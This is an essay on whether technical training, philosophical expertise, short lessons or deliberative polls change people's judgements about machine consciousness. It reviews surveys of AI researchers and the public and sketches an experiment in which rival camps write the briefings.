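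Random assignment controls for selection. If a university course on consciousness has more applicants than places, the university can hold a lottery, and researchers can survey winners and losers at the end of term. Both groups wanted to take the course, so a difference between them most likely comes from the teaching. To separate the effect of clarifying the questions from the effect of teaching a theory, the university could also assign the winners at random to a functionalist teacher or a follower of Searle. If both classes distinguish the two senses of "see" more carefully but reach opposite views about machines, they have learned both a distinction and a theory, and researchers can measure how much each contributed. One term is much less training than a doctorate, though, so finding no difference would be only weak evidence that training has no effect.

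Training could also change which intuition people act on without changing the intuitions themselves, if Knobe (2026) is right that many people feel pulled both ways. The Experimental Philosophy Blog summarises two studies in which he and Hannikainen looked for such conflicts across fifteen thought experiments, first by asking participants and then by tracking their mouse movements as they answered. The more popular an answer was, the more drawn to it were the people who rejected it. Nobody seems to have tried this with Jimmy. If philosophers' cursors drifted towards "yes" before they answered "no", that would suggest they share the lay intuition but have learned to overrule it.

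Even with perfect data, people might disagree about whether a change in someone's answers counts as clarification. In *Forming Impressions* on The Brains Blog, Elijah Chudnoff describes much of philosophy as philosophers talking one another into what they consider better intuitions, and argues that experts can do this for novices too. Suppose a teacher tells a student to set aside the red box and attend to what seeing it is like, and the student then stops saying that Jimmy saw red. Even if they agreed on every answer the student gave before and after the lesson, Chalmers would probably say that the student has noticed something that was there all along, while Sytsma, who doesn't believe in phenomenal consciousness, would say that the student has picked up a philosophers' theory.

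## What technical training changes

Unlike most philosophers, AI researchers know how a program runs on hardware and how developers train a language model, though few have studied consciousness. If laypeople misjudge machine minds because they misunderstand how the machines work, AI researchers should answer differently from them.

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults, and they published the results in 2025. The researchers had all published in leading machine learning conferences or journals in 2022. The US adults came from Prolific, whose users tend to see less of a mind in machines than the wider public does. Both groups read the definition of subjective experience quoted earlier, which also included the words "there is something it is like to be that AI system", and could reread it by moving the cursor over the term.

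The sample included 6.2% of the 9,407 researchers who received an invitation. The email offered the equivalent of $50 and mentioned AI but not consciousness, so people couldn't sign up out of interest in consciousness. But such a low response rate could still bias the sample in other ways. For example, 42% of those who gave an academic position were PhD students, who may have more time for surveys than professors do.

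### Similar forecasts

Some respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain years. The others gave the years by which such a system would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. Everyone then estimated the chance that one would never exist. The table shows the median answers.

| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
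| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that there will never be one | 10% | 25% |
| Year when it is 10% likely | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when it is 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when it is 90% likely | 2100 | 2075 |

People who were asked to name years had to enter one and couldn't answer "never", even though for many of them no year was an honest answer. Someone who sees a 25% chance that AI will never have experiences can't name a year by which it is 90% likely to have them, because the probability can't exceed 75%. A quarter of the public put the chance of "never" at 70% or more, so for them the probability stays below even 50%.

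The effect appears in the estimates for late in the century. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers to compare the two versions. On these curves, the public's median probability for 2100 was 70% among people who were asked about fixed years and 97% among those who named the years themselves. But the year in which the probability reached 50% was about 2050 for both groups in both versions.

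The groups' halfway dates didn't differ reliably, although AI researchers were less likely to say "never". People within each group disagreed widely. The middle half of the AI researchers' answers for 2100 ran from 30% to 95%, and the public's from 24% to 95%. Although the medians for 2024 were low, 17% of AI researchers and 18% of the public said in response to an earlier question that AI was already more likely than not to have subjective experience.

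### Could a good therapist feel nothing?

The two groups disagreed much more about which tasks require subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues listed 13 tasks and asked which ones an AI system would need subjective experience to do at least as well as a skilled human. The table gives the share who said a task requires it.

| Task | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
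| Make fair sentencing decisions as a judge | 33% | 61% |
| Write a book that captures the human condition | 34% | 56% |
| Teach | 23% | 38% |
| Develop a major scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
| Pass for a person in an online chat | 21% | 31% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 10% | 20% |

Technical training plausibly affects how people answer questions about machine minds. A layperson may reason that a therapist comforts people by feeling for them, so a machine would have to do the same. Someone who trains language models knows another way to produce comforting sentences, which is to adjust billions of numbers until such sentences become likely. That knowledge is relevant to whether a task requires experience, but it doesn't settle whether a machine that does the task has experiences anyway.

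Some of the disagreement may also be about what counts as doing the job well. If part of a therapist's job is to care about the patient, an unfeeling machine fails at the job even if its patients improve, and knowing how to program would not change that.

Only 2% to 9% of respondents, depending on the task, chose "I don't know", although nobody knows what conscious experience is for. In the Sentience Institute's census-matched survey that year, 38% weren't sure whether any current AI was sentient. People seem to find it easier to judge whether a task such as therapy requires conscious experience than whether a machine has it.

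The answers also suggest how people could reach similar forecasts through different reasoning. Suppose two people both expect excellent AI therapists by 2050. One believes that only a machine with feelings could do the work, so she also expects machines with feelings by 2050. The other, who doesn't share that belief, would need a separate reason to expect them. If an AI therapist helps the first person, she must conclude that it has feelings, deny that it is a good therapist, or give up her belief about therapy.

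### Explaining what a robot does

Knowing how a machine works may also change how people explain its behaviour. Researchers in Italy compared roboticists, who had or were studying for a doctorate, with qualified and trainee psychotherapists who had spent about as long in education. Participants looked at 34 short picture stories in which iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, did everyday things. For each story they moved a slider between a mechanical explanation, such as poor calibration, and a mental one, such as curiosity. Scores ranged from 0, for fully mechanical explanations throughout, to 100, for fully mental ones.

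The 12 roboticists who finished the test averaged 36.7, and the 14 psychotherapists averaged 51.9. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 28 points. The researchers also simulated the comparison 10,000 times, and 66% of the runs gave a significant difference. This adds no support for a real difference, because they assumed in the simulation that the observed averages were the true ones.

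It is also unclear what produced the gap. All 14 psychotherapists were women and nine of the 12 roboticists were men, so the gap may reflect gender rather than training. Even if training did produce it, the roboticists' training might have made them less inclined to mention mental states, or the psychotherapists' training might have made them more inclined to, since their work involves explaining behaviour by what people want and fear.

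Before the test, the researchers recorded participants' resting brain activity for five minutes. The psychotherapists had stronger activity in the gamma range (28 to 45 cycles a second) at five electrodes towards the back right of the head. The researchers link such activity to thinking about other people's mental states. They had also expected a difference in the slower beta range but didn't find one. Since they made the recordings before anyone had judged the robot, the gamma result can at most show that the two groups' brains differ at rest, not what the participants believed about iCub.

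We can't learn that from the test scores either. The test measures readiness to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means explaining and predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A chess player may say the computer wants to protect its queen, and thinking this way may be the best way to predict its next move, without supposing it has any feelings about the queen. Someone can also explain behaviour mechanically without denying that there is a mind behind it. A doctor who explains a patient's knee jerk as a reflex doesn't doubt that the patient is conscious.

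Roboticists' lower scores may only show that they can think of more mechanical explanations. When iCub stares at the wrong object, a layperson may not be able to think of a better explanation than curiosity, while an engineer knows several things that could have gone wrong with the cameras.

### People who study digital minds

In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed people who had thought about the subject much more. Their 67 respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a "digital mind" as any computer system capable of subjective experience, but asked respondents to consider only those whose lives could go about as well or as badly as a human's.

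The median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will create one. The median estimates for creation were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues gave similar forecasts, but they were asked only about subjective experience of any kind. The question about digital minds was more demanding, so the specialists who answered it were probably more confident than the AI researchers.

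Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, although they expected the first digital mind to come from machine learning. Many gave the functionalist reason that experience depends on how a brain is organised, which a computer could copy. Some argued that if surgeons replaced your neurons one by one with chips that did the same jobs, you would go on thinking and talking as before, and it would be odd if your experiences faded while you kept insisting that they hadn't. Sceptics replied that experience might require living tissue, or that functionalism about computers is probably false. Despite knowing a great deal, respondents still disagreed about whether the right organisation is enough for experience, the same question that divides functionalists from Searle.

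The 90% figure has a serious selection problem, as Caviola and Saad emphasise. They recruited through research groups and professional networks in the field, and somebody who thinks digital minds are impossible is unlikely to study them for a living. In a podcast interview, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola says that only about 23% of ordinary people who have never thought about AI consciousness consider it possible in principle. He adds that people could instead become more convinced as they learn the arguments. As with philosophers, a single survey can't separate the effects of training from those of selection.

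Caviola finds some reassurance in the AI researchers, who gave forecasts similar to the specialists' although they weren't chosen for their interest in consciousness. This match is slight evidence that the specialists' forecasts aren't inflated. It would be stronger evidence if the researchers' forecasts had differed from the public's. Anyone who relies on it has to explain why people on Prolific gave much the same forecasts without any expertise.

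The lay figure of 23% is also hard to reconcile with those forecasts. At least half the members of the public who gave a forecast for 2100 put the chance of AI with subjective experience at 60% or more, which would make no sense if they thought it impossible. The two samples may have been very different, but the form of the question probably matters more. Someone who would simply say no when asked whether a machine could ever be conscious may feel that 0% sounds closed-minded when asked for a percentage. The gap between the 90% and the 23% therefore doesn't measure how much specialists and laypeople disagree. The 90% is also a probability, so it can't be compared directly with the 23%, which is a share of people.

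### Who counts as an expert?

Dreksler and colleagues asked whose views matter for deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience. The table shows how many respondents rated each group's opinions and expertise "very" or "extremely" important.

| Whose view | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers | 77% | 78% |
| Neuroscientists and psychologists | 75% | 73% |
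| AI ethics researchers | 66% | 77% |
| Philosophers who study consciousness | 58% | 54% |
| The AI system itself | 34% | 48% |
| The public | 32% | 45% |

Both groups put technical researchers at or near the top. That makes sense for part of the question, because whether a chatbot keeps any record of earlier conversations, or whether a robot has anything like a damage signal, is a matter of engineering. A philosopher who gets these facts wrong can reason well and still reach wrong conclusions about the machine.

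Engineers can agree on every detail of a system and still disagree about whether it feels anything. In 2022 an engineer at Google said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and most people in the field dismissed the claim, as Loakman and Lin recall in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026). His critics could reject the claim without knowing more about the model than he did, because they disagreed with him about what its fluent talk was evidence of.

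*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a method that separates rating a system's features from estimating whether it is conscious. Experts rate how far the system has various features that might indicate consciousness. The researchers then calculate the probability that it is conscious under each of several "stances", or views about what consciousness involves. For the language models of 2024, six experts rated every feature and ten more rated some of them. Each calculation started from a probability centred on one in six.

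An example with invented numbers shows why the stance matters. Suppose the probability that a computer system is conscious starts at one in six, which is odds of 1 to 5, and engineers then establish beyond doubt that the system monitors its own internal states. On one stance, conscious systems are ten times as likely as other systems to do this, so the odds rise to 10 to 5 and the probability to about 67%. On a stance that counts only living tissue, self-monitoring in a computer is no evidence either way, so the probability stays at about 17%. The engineers' finding is the same in both cases, and they have no special knowledge of whether it should multiply the odds by ten or leave them unchanged.

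Neuroscientists and philosophers of consciousness know more about that factor, though not enough to agree on it. Forecasters know how to turn scattered evidence about the future into probabilities, but they get no more feedback on machine experience than philosophers do. In 2040 they will be able to check whether somebody has built a brain simulation, but perhaps not whether it feels anything. The seven forecasters in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median chance of 15% that digital minds would exist by 2040, compared with 50% among the AI specialists. It isn't obvious which group is the more expert on that question.

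### What agreement between experts and the public shows

AI researchers and people without their technical background give similar forecasts, so one could argue that survey respondents might not need that background.

This would follow only if AI researchers had all the background the question requires, and they seem to lack the philosophical part. Before defining subjective experience in full, Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents which of eight capacities a thing must have to be conscious. Only 53% of AI researchers and 51% of the public included subjective experience, which is what most philosophers in this debate mean by consciousness, while 79% and 88% included self-awareness. Some respondents may have been confused by the description of subjective experience ("capable of having experiences that feel like something from a single point ..."), but a degree in machine learning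 evidently doesn't teach people how philosophers use the word "conscious".

Technical training also doesn't make researchers' answers independent of the wording. When Dreksler and colleagues asked 254 of the AI researchers about systems that could feel pain and suffering, the median probability for 2100 was 40%, compared with 70% for subjective experience. A lower figure is reasonable, because a machine might see colours and never suffer. Still, the size of the drop suggests that many hadn't been thinking about pain when they made the first forecast, although the definition had mentioned it.

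The public made a similar distinction. Asked when AI would more likely than not have each capacity, 47% said "never" for pleasure or pain, but only 24% did for subjective experience. At least 22% must therefore have expected machines to have experiences but no pleasure or pain. Untrained respondents similarly said that Jimmy, the robot, saw red but felt nothing. AI researchers showed the same pattern more weakly, with figures of 21% and 12%.

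Loakman and Lin also found that technical training matters more for some questions than for others. In 2025, they compared 76 AI practitioners with 212 members of the public. Three quarters of the public strongly denied that AI could be creative, but only a third of practitioners did. Roughly half of all respondents strongly denied that AI is or will become capable of thought and consciousness, and the two groups differed less on this question. This fits the idea that practitioners know more about what models can produce than about what it would take for a model to feel. However, the participants were volunteers recruited through mailing lists and social media, and 30% of the public sample worked in technology.

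Agreement is better evidence when the people who agree know different things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites both the AI researchers' median of 1% for 2024 and the 3.4% of philosophers who accepted or leaned towards consciousness in the AI of 2020 as reasons to be sceptical about present systems. Each group has knowledge that the other mostly lacks. But neither was judging the systems of 2026, and they could agree even if the philosophers were wrong about how the machines work and the researchers were wrong about what consciousness is.

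For 2040, the median forecast on Dreksler and colleagues' fitted curves was 33% among AI researchers and 36% among the public. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics gave 35%, despite the stricter definition. The groups could hold different views on the underlying questions and still give similar forecasts, because each forecast combines at least two judgements: the chance that somebody builds a machine with certain workings by 2040, and the chance that a machine with those workings would have experiences.

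Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the machine will exist and 40% sure that it would feel something, while a philosopher is 40% sure of the first and 90% sure of the second. Both multiply their two numbers and forecast 36%. If the engineer deferred to the philosopher about feeling, and the philosopher deferred to the engineer about whether the machine will exist, both would use 90% for each part and forecast 81%. If each were instead 40% sure about their own subject and 90% sure about the other's, they would again start at 36%, but deferring to each other would lower their forecast to 16%.

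The two groups' agreement at 36% therefore doesn't show whether their combined knowledge supports a high or low forecast. Researchers could find out by asking everyone for the two probabilities separately. A layperson who answered 36% might have no firm view on either probability.

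## Teaching respondents, or letting them deliberate, before asking

Comparing AI researchers with the public can't separate the effects of training from those of selection. A cleaner test is to teach a randomly chosen part of an untrained sample and then ask everyone the same questions. Chen and colleagues did this in November 2024 with 470 US adults, using short videos about large language models.

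### Three short lessons

Each video lasted less than five minutes. All three had the same narrator and similar passages on how models learn from text, but their main sections differed. The "machine" video explained how a model predicts the next word. The "tool" video listed uses and gave tips on writing requests. The "companion" video compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend who cares about you. A fourth group watched no video.

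Everyone then rated how capable current models are of 40 things, such as remembering things and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The table gives the average ratings.

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups combined |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| "Cognitive" | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| "Emotional" | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| "Physiological" | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were doing more than repeating what they had heard. The machine video, which came closest to technical training, didn't detectably change what people thought models were capable of, but it made them feel more positive about models than people who had watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48).

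The "emotional" scale also includes free will, beliefs and self-awareness, so a rise on it is only weak evidence that viewers thought a model could feel something.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had much the same effect. Participants also answered factual questions with the help of an invented chatbot called Theta, which sometimes contradicted itself. For example, it might say that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then mention a complete ban on diving there. The video people had watched made no overall difference to how often they accepted Theta's answers. But when Theta contradicted itself, viewers of the machine video accepted its answer 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants.

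### Why the machine video changed so little

Perhaps five minutes was too short. Chen and colleagues quizzed viewers of the machine video, but someone could pass by remembering that the mechanism is called "attention" and that models need a lot of data. Working out what the mechanism implies about a model's mind takes much more understanding. Still, the people who watched this video in the second study were warier of Theta's contradictions, so they seem to have learned some of the lesson.

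Viewers may also have already believed what the lesson implied. Emotional ratings averaged 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so no video could have lowered them much. The cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall, so their lack of change is more informative. But with fewer than 120 people in each group, the first study could easily have missed a change of 0.2 points in the overall average.

It's also unclear whether an accurate explanation should have raised or lowered the cognitive ratings. "Paying attention" was one of the 40 capacities, and viewers had just heard in the machine video that attention helps a model "pay attention" to clues in the text, so careful listeners had a new reason to rate that capacity higher.

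Alternatively, people may not consider how a model works when they judge whether it has a mind. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 2,000 conversations between people and language models. Warmth and empathy predicted how humanlike people found a model. Competence predicted how much they trusted it and how useful they found it, but not how humanlike it seemed. If people look for warmth, a lesson about word probabilities doesn't change the evidence they rely on, while the companion video gave them more of that evidence.

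Ignoring the mechanism might even be reasonable, since people who agree about how a model works can still disagree about whether it feels anything.

Follow-up experiments could test these explanations. A longer course with a harder test would show whether five minutes was too little. Teaching people who start with high ratings, such as devoted users of companion chatbots, would leave room for ratings to fall. Describing systems with different mechanisms to different people would show whether any fact about the mechanism changes their answers.

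### Kauppinen's case for conversation

A video can't notice that a viewer has misunderstood it. Kauppinen thinks surveys have the same defect, and that this makes them useless for testing what philosophers say about ordinary concepts. On his account, "we would say that..." is shorthand for a claim about what people would say under three conditions:

1. They are competent with the concept. Nobody would test a theory of knowledge on a small child.
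2. They judge in good conditions, with enough care and information to avoid slips. He borrows an example from Saul Kripke about people who forget to carry when they add large numbers. They still mean addition by "plus", and they would accept the correction.
3. Only the meaning of the words influences their answer. It would be odd to announce that you ate lunch voluntarily, because it suggests that you usually don't, but it would still be true.

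Kauppinen calls judgements that meet these conditions "robust" intuitions and the rest "surface" intuitions. A survey can't separate them by counting answers, since the majority may be mistaken. A control question doesn't solve this, he argues, because the researcher must decide what counts as using the concept correctly before writing one.

Kauppinen therefore recommends talking to people. In a study by Shaun Nichols, about 85% of students said that a psychopath who doesn't care about hurting others still understands that it's wrong. Kauppinen would ask them about a friend who claims to be convinced that eating meat is wrong but has no inclination to stop. Anyone who doubts that the friend is really convinced then has to reconsider their answer about the psychopath or explain how the two cases differ.

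Most untrained people say that Jimmy, a simple robot, saw red but felt no pain. In the same conversation about Jimmy, Chalmers might ask whether these answers are consistent, since seeing red and feeling pain are both experiences. Sytsma would see nothing to correct. A respondent who wanted to be consistent could either deny that Jimmy saw red or grant that he felt pain, and the questioner's tone may suggest which. Kauppinen admits that dialogue is "never free of the danger of leading the witness".

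The first condition is harder to meet for consciousness than for knowledge or addition. Competent users of a concept can be identified only if speakers share that concept, and researchers still disagree about whether ordinary speakers share a concept of consciousness. If they don't, even the most skilful questioner can only introduce the concept to them rather than elicit it.

Kauppinen also thinks that philosophers can often rely on reflection instead of the conversations, because other speakers have been correcting their use of ordinary words since childhood. That may be true of "know" and "promise", but people haven't had the way they talk about brain simulations corrected like this.

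### Running the conversation as an experiment

Nadelhoffer and Nahmias, in *The Past and Future of Experimental Philosophy*, reply that researchers could hold Kauppinen's conversations under controlled conditions, talking to many people, classifying the answers systematically and comparing the results. A philosopher who chats with friends and students has a small, unusual sample and may selectively remember the conversations that supported her view.

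They also suggest that researchers "go conditional", reporting what people say under specified conditions and leaving others to argue about whether those conditions are right. This would suit surveys about machine minds. Functionalists and their opponents could each say in advance what a respondent has to understand, and researchers could report the answers of people who meet each standard.

Experimenters have already tried one correction of the kind Kauppinen has in mind. In a study by Knobe, a company chairman starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will harm the environment. Of the respondents, 82% said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme helped the environment instead, 77% said he did *not* help it intentionally. Some critics thought respondents called the harm intentional only because they wanted to blame the chairman. Alfred Mele predicted that respondents would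 change their answers if reminded that people can be to blame for things they didn't do intentionally.

Nadelhoffer and Nahmias report that researchers tested this by first asking participants about a drunk driver. Nearly everyone agreed that the driver was to blame for a death he hadn't caused intentionally, and then they answered the question about the chairman much as earlier participants had. Sytsma and colleagues call this sort of variation "turning the dials" and describe it as common in experimental philosophy.

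This is a good reply to the claim that experiments could never reach robust intuitions, but it doesn't show that surveys about machines have reached them. Every respondent got the same reminder about the driver, but someone who thinks "conscious" means "switched on" needs a different correction from someone who thinks a person is steering Jimmy by remote control.

### Listening to people answer

Researchers can use think-aloud interviews to find out which corrections people need. The interviewer asks someone to say whatever goes through their mind as they answer the survey, and mostly just encourages them to keep talking, because asking "Why do you think that?" can prompt people to invent a theory on the spot. If someone says "well, it's always on, so I suppose it's conscious", researchers learn of a misunderstanding they couldn't have seen from the person's rating alone.

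Chen and colleagues held such interviews with eight people to choose their 40 capacities. They concluded that the draft had too many items about sensing and feeling and that people were interested in the intellectual ones, so they replaced six sensing and feeling items with items such as "having intelligence" and "paying attention". They dropped "experiencing pain", which is about as close as a survey item gets to what philosophers mean by consciousness. Interviews can provide good evidence that people misread a question, and that is a stronger reason to remove it than people finding it repetitive or silly.

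Small samples can also miss common mistakes. If one person in five takes "conscious" to mean "awake", the chance that none of eight interviewees makes that mistake is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. With 20 interviewees it falls to about 1%. Even then, the interviews would show only that the mistake occurs. To measure how common it is, researchers would have to ask a larger sample a question designed to detect it. They could also have a second group answer silently, to check whether thinking aloud changes the answers.

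### Deliberative polls

Caviola recommends adding interviews and "deliberative engagement" to ordinary surveys about AI sentience. The best-known form of deliberative engagement is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), it aims to find out what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue given the time and resources to consider it properly. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the argument for such polls as "fundamentally counterfactual". Kauppinen's claims about what people would say in better conditions are similarly counterfactual.

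In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave towards users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the steps:

1. YouGov surveyed about 16,000 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Of the 5,476 who were interested in taking part, 3,974 received an invitation and 1,502 went into a control group.
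2. Participants could read briefing materials on 38 policy proposals, with arguments for and against. An advisory committee had checked the materials.
3. Over a weekend, participants discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Software managed the queue of speakers and prompted people who hadn't spoken.
4. Each group chose questions for panels of competing experts, who answered them in sessions for everyone.
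5. The 1,545 participants and 1,108 members of the control group took the survey again.

The control group shows how much opinions change when people just answer the survey twice, or follow the news in between. The comparison isn't perfect, because only 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. YouGov weighted both groups by age, gender and education, but it couldn't correct for differences in people's willingness to spend a weekend in discussion.

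Participants' knowledge improved only modestly, although the briefing contained the answer to every question on the knowledge test. Among Americans, who spent a whole weekend on the subject, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 34% to 50%, but the share who could pick an accurate definition of how chatbots work rose only from 29.5% to 37.3%. In Brazil, the latter share fell slightly. A survey that explains functional equivalence in one paragraph is unlikely to teach respondents more.

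Some opinions changed a good deal anyway. In Spain, support for one version of a proposal to make chatbots as humanlike as possible rose from 46% to 62%. In Germany, support for letting informed users do as they like with chatbots, including having romantic relationships, rose from 26% to 37%. German opposition stayed at about 50%, while the share answering "do not know" fell from 13% to 5%. Many of the new supporters therefore probably had no opinion before, and deliberation should help people like them most.

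The arguments may not explain all of these changes. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, so some may have changed their minds because they had tried a chatbot. The share who thought AI had a positive impact also rose in all four countries. People may conclude this once they know more, but Meta makes chatbots, and an organiser with an interest in the answer will always raise doubts. A poll on machine consciousness would raise the same doubts if an AI company paid for it.

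More recent polls have dealt with other rules for AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law about automated decisions, with 202 participants from across the United States and a control group of 273. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it with safeguards such as having to approve an action first. Participants in all three polls were deciding what companies should do, not whether an AI system feels anything.

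### Reading and talking

Surveying people only before and after the whole event can't separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion. A 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea, on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, reduced this problem by surveying people before they received any information, after the presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes this design and also reports that simulated citizens, built with language models from real participants' records, failed to reproduce the panel's starting opinions or its later changes. Researchers therefore can't save money by replacing the participants with language models.

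Separating the stages matters because discussion tends to make people's opinions converge whether or not they learn anything. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people prepared for a group discussion in different ways. Discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group after every kind of preparation, and narrowed it most after AI-guided preparation. The total change in individual opinions was almost identical across conditions. A group that agrees about brain simulations after discussion may have followed the better argument or its most confident member. Group members also influence each other, so 100 people in ten groups provide less evidence than 100 people who answer alone.

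### Birch's division of labour

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a way to use deliberation without asking citizens to settle the science. Experts first work out which views about a system's sentience are reasonable given the evidence, but they don't have to agree on one. Birch calls the system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence supports a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough to identify possible harms and precautions. For such a system, a panel of ordinary citizens then considers which precautions would be proportionate.

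Birch asks the panel to check that a precaution is permissible in principle, reduces the risk enough, goes no further than is reasonably necessary, and is consistent with how society treats similar risks. If experts decided that a certain brain simulation was a sentience candidate, the panel might compare banning such simulations with letting researchers run them only for short periods and without anything resembling injury. If the panel thought those limits reduced the risk enough, a ban would go further than is reasonably necessary.

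This approach asks citizens about something they are entitled to decide, but their decision is hard to separate from the experts' judgement of how likely machines are to suffer. A 1% chance of suffering justifies less expense than a 50% chance. If the experts say only that both estimates are reasonable, panel members have to choose between them, and they may fall back on the intuitions they would have used in an ordinary survey. Somebody also has to choose the experts. Caviola mentions consciousness researchers, philosophers, AI scientists and neuroscientists as candidates, and these groups could easily disagree about which estimates are reasonable.

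### Do taught respondents just repeat the teacher's theory?

The companion video shows that five minutes of one-sided teaching can change people's answers about machine minds. Presenting facts that everybody accepts can also favor a theory. The machine video said that models "simply predict what word comes next", and its graphics showed the model as a box, while the companion video showed a robot. All camps accept that models predict the next word, but "simply" suggests that nothing else could be going on. It is just as true that a neuron simply fires when enough signals reach it.

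Respondents may not notice that this has happened. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than people who had watched none (4.95 versus 4.47 out of 7). Because the videos gave three quite different accounts of what a language model is, feeling better informed is poor evidence of having learned the truth.

Having several camps check a briefing helps, but balancing it still requires choosing which views to include and how much space to give each. A briefing split evenly between functionalists and followers of Searle implies that these are the only two serious views. Adding Tononi's integrated information theory and dualism would leave less room for each view and might only confuse respondents.

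But an argument can change respondents' minds without distorting their views. Jurors who acquit after hearing the defence have been persuaded, and they also know more. We would worry if they had heard only one lawyer, or if they liked the lawyer and couldn't remember the evidence. An experiment can check for both problems in respondents.

### An experiment with rival teachers

Suppose researchers want to know whether untrained people, once they understand the question, think that a computer simulating a human brain would have experiences. They could proceed as follows:

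1. Functionalists write one briefing and followers of Searle write another. Both explain subjective experience, simulation, functional equivalence and the difference between a program and its hardware, then argue for their own side. Each camp may correct factual errors in the other's briefing but may not touch its arguments.
2. Everyone answers the question about the simulation and takes a knowledge test. Both camps must accept the test's answers, and its questions must use new examples, such as whether a dreamer has experiences or whether the same simulation could run on different chips.
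3. The researchers randomly assign people to read the functionalist briefing, Searle's side or nothing.
4. Everyone answers the question and takes a new version of the test.
5. The two briefed groups read the other side's briefing and answer again. A month later, everyone answers once more.

The table shows four imaginary results from step 4. In each, 40% of every group said yes at the start.

| Possible result | Yes after functionalist briefing | Yes after Searle's side | Yes after no briefing |
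|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 55% | 40% |
| B | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| D | 70% | 35% | 40% |

As with university courses, A would suggest better understanding, and B, where each group moved towards its teachers' view, would suggest persuasion. In both C and D, the two briefed groups average 52.5%, 12.5 points above the group that read nothing. In D, however, both groups moved towards their teachers' views, so the average may have risen only because the functionalists wrote better. In C, the people taught by Searle's followers became more willing to say yes even though their teachers argued for the opposite answer, so a clearer grasp of the question is a more likely explanation than persuasion.

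That shift is only five points, which could easily be chance with 600 people in each group. With 2,000 in each, the margin of error on the difference would be about three points.

The knowledge test provides a further check, because if understanding changed people's minds, the change should be largest among those whose scores improved most. If people who learned nothing changed their views just as much, the cause was probably the briefing's tone or its authors' authority. This check is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because researchers can't randomly decide who learns.

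Step 5 shows what respondents think after everyone has heard both sides. If the gap in B closes, it came from hearing only one side. If each group still favors the side it read first, the order of teaching determined its answer, when the arguments should have.

Even result A has a possible flaw. Functionalists and followers of Searle both believe in subjective experience, so both briefings might teach readers this shared theory. Sytsma would certainly suspect this, so the researchers could let him write a third briefing. If his readers' views shifted in the same direction as the other readers' views, the suspicion would be much harder to maintain.
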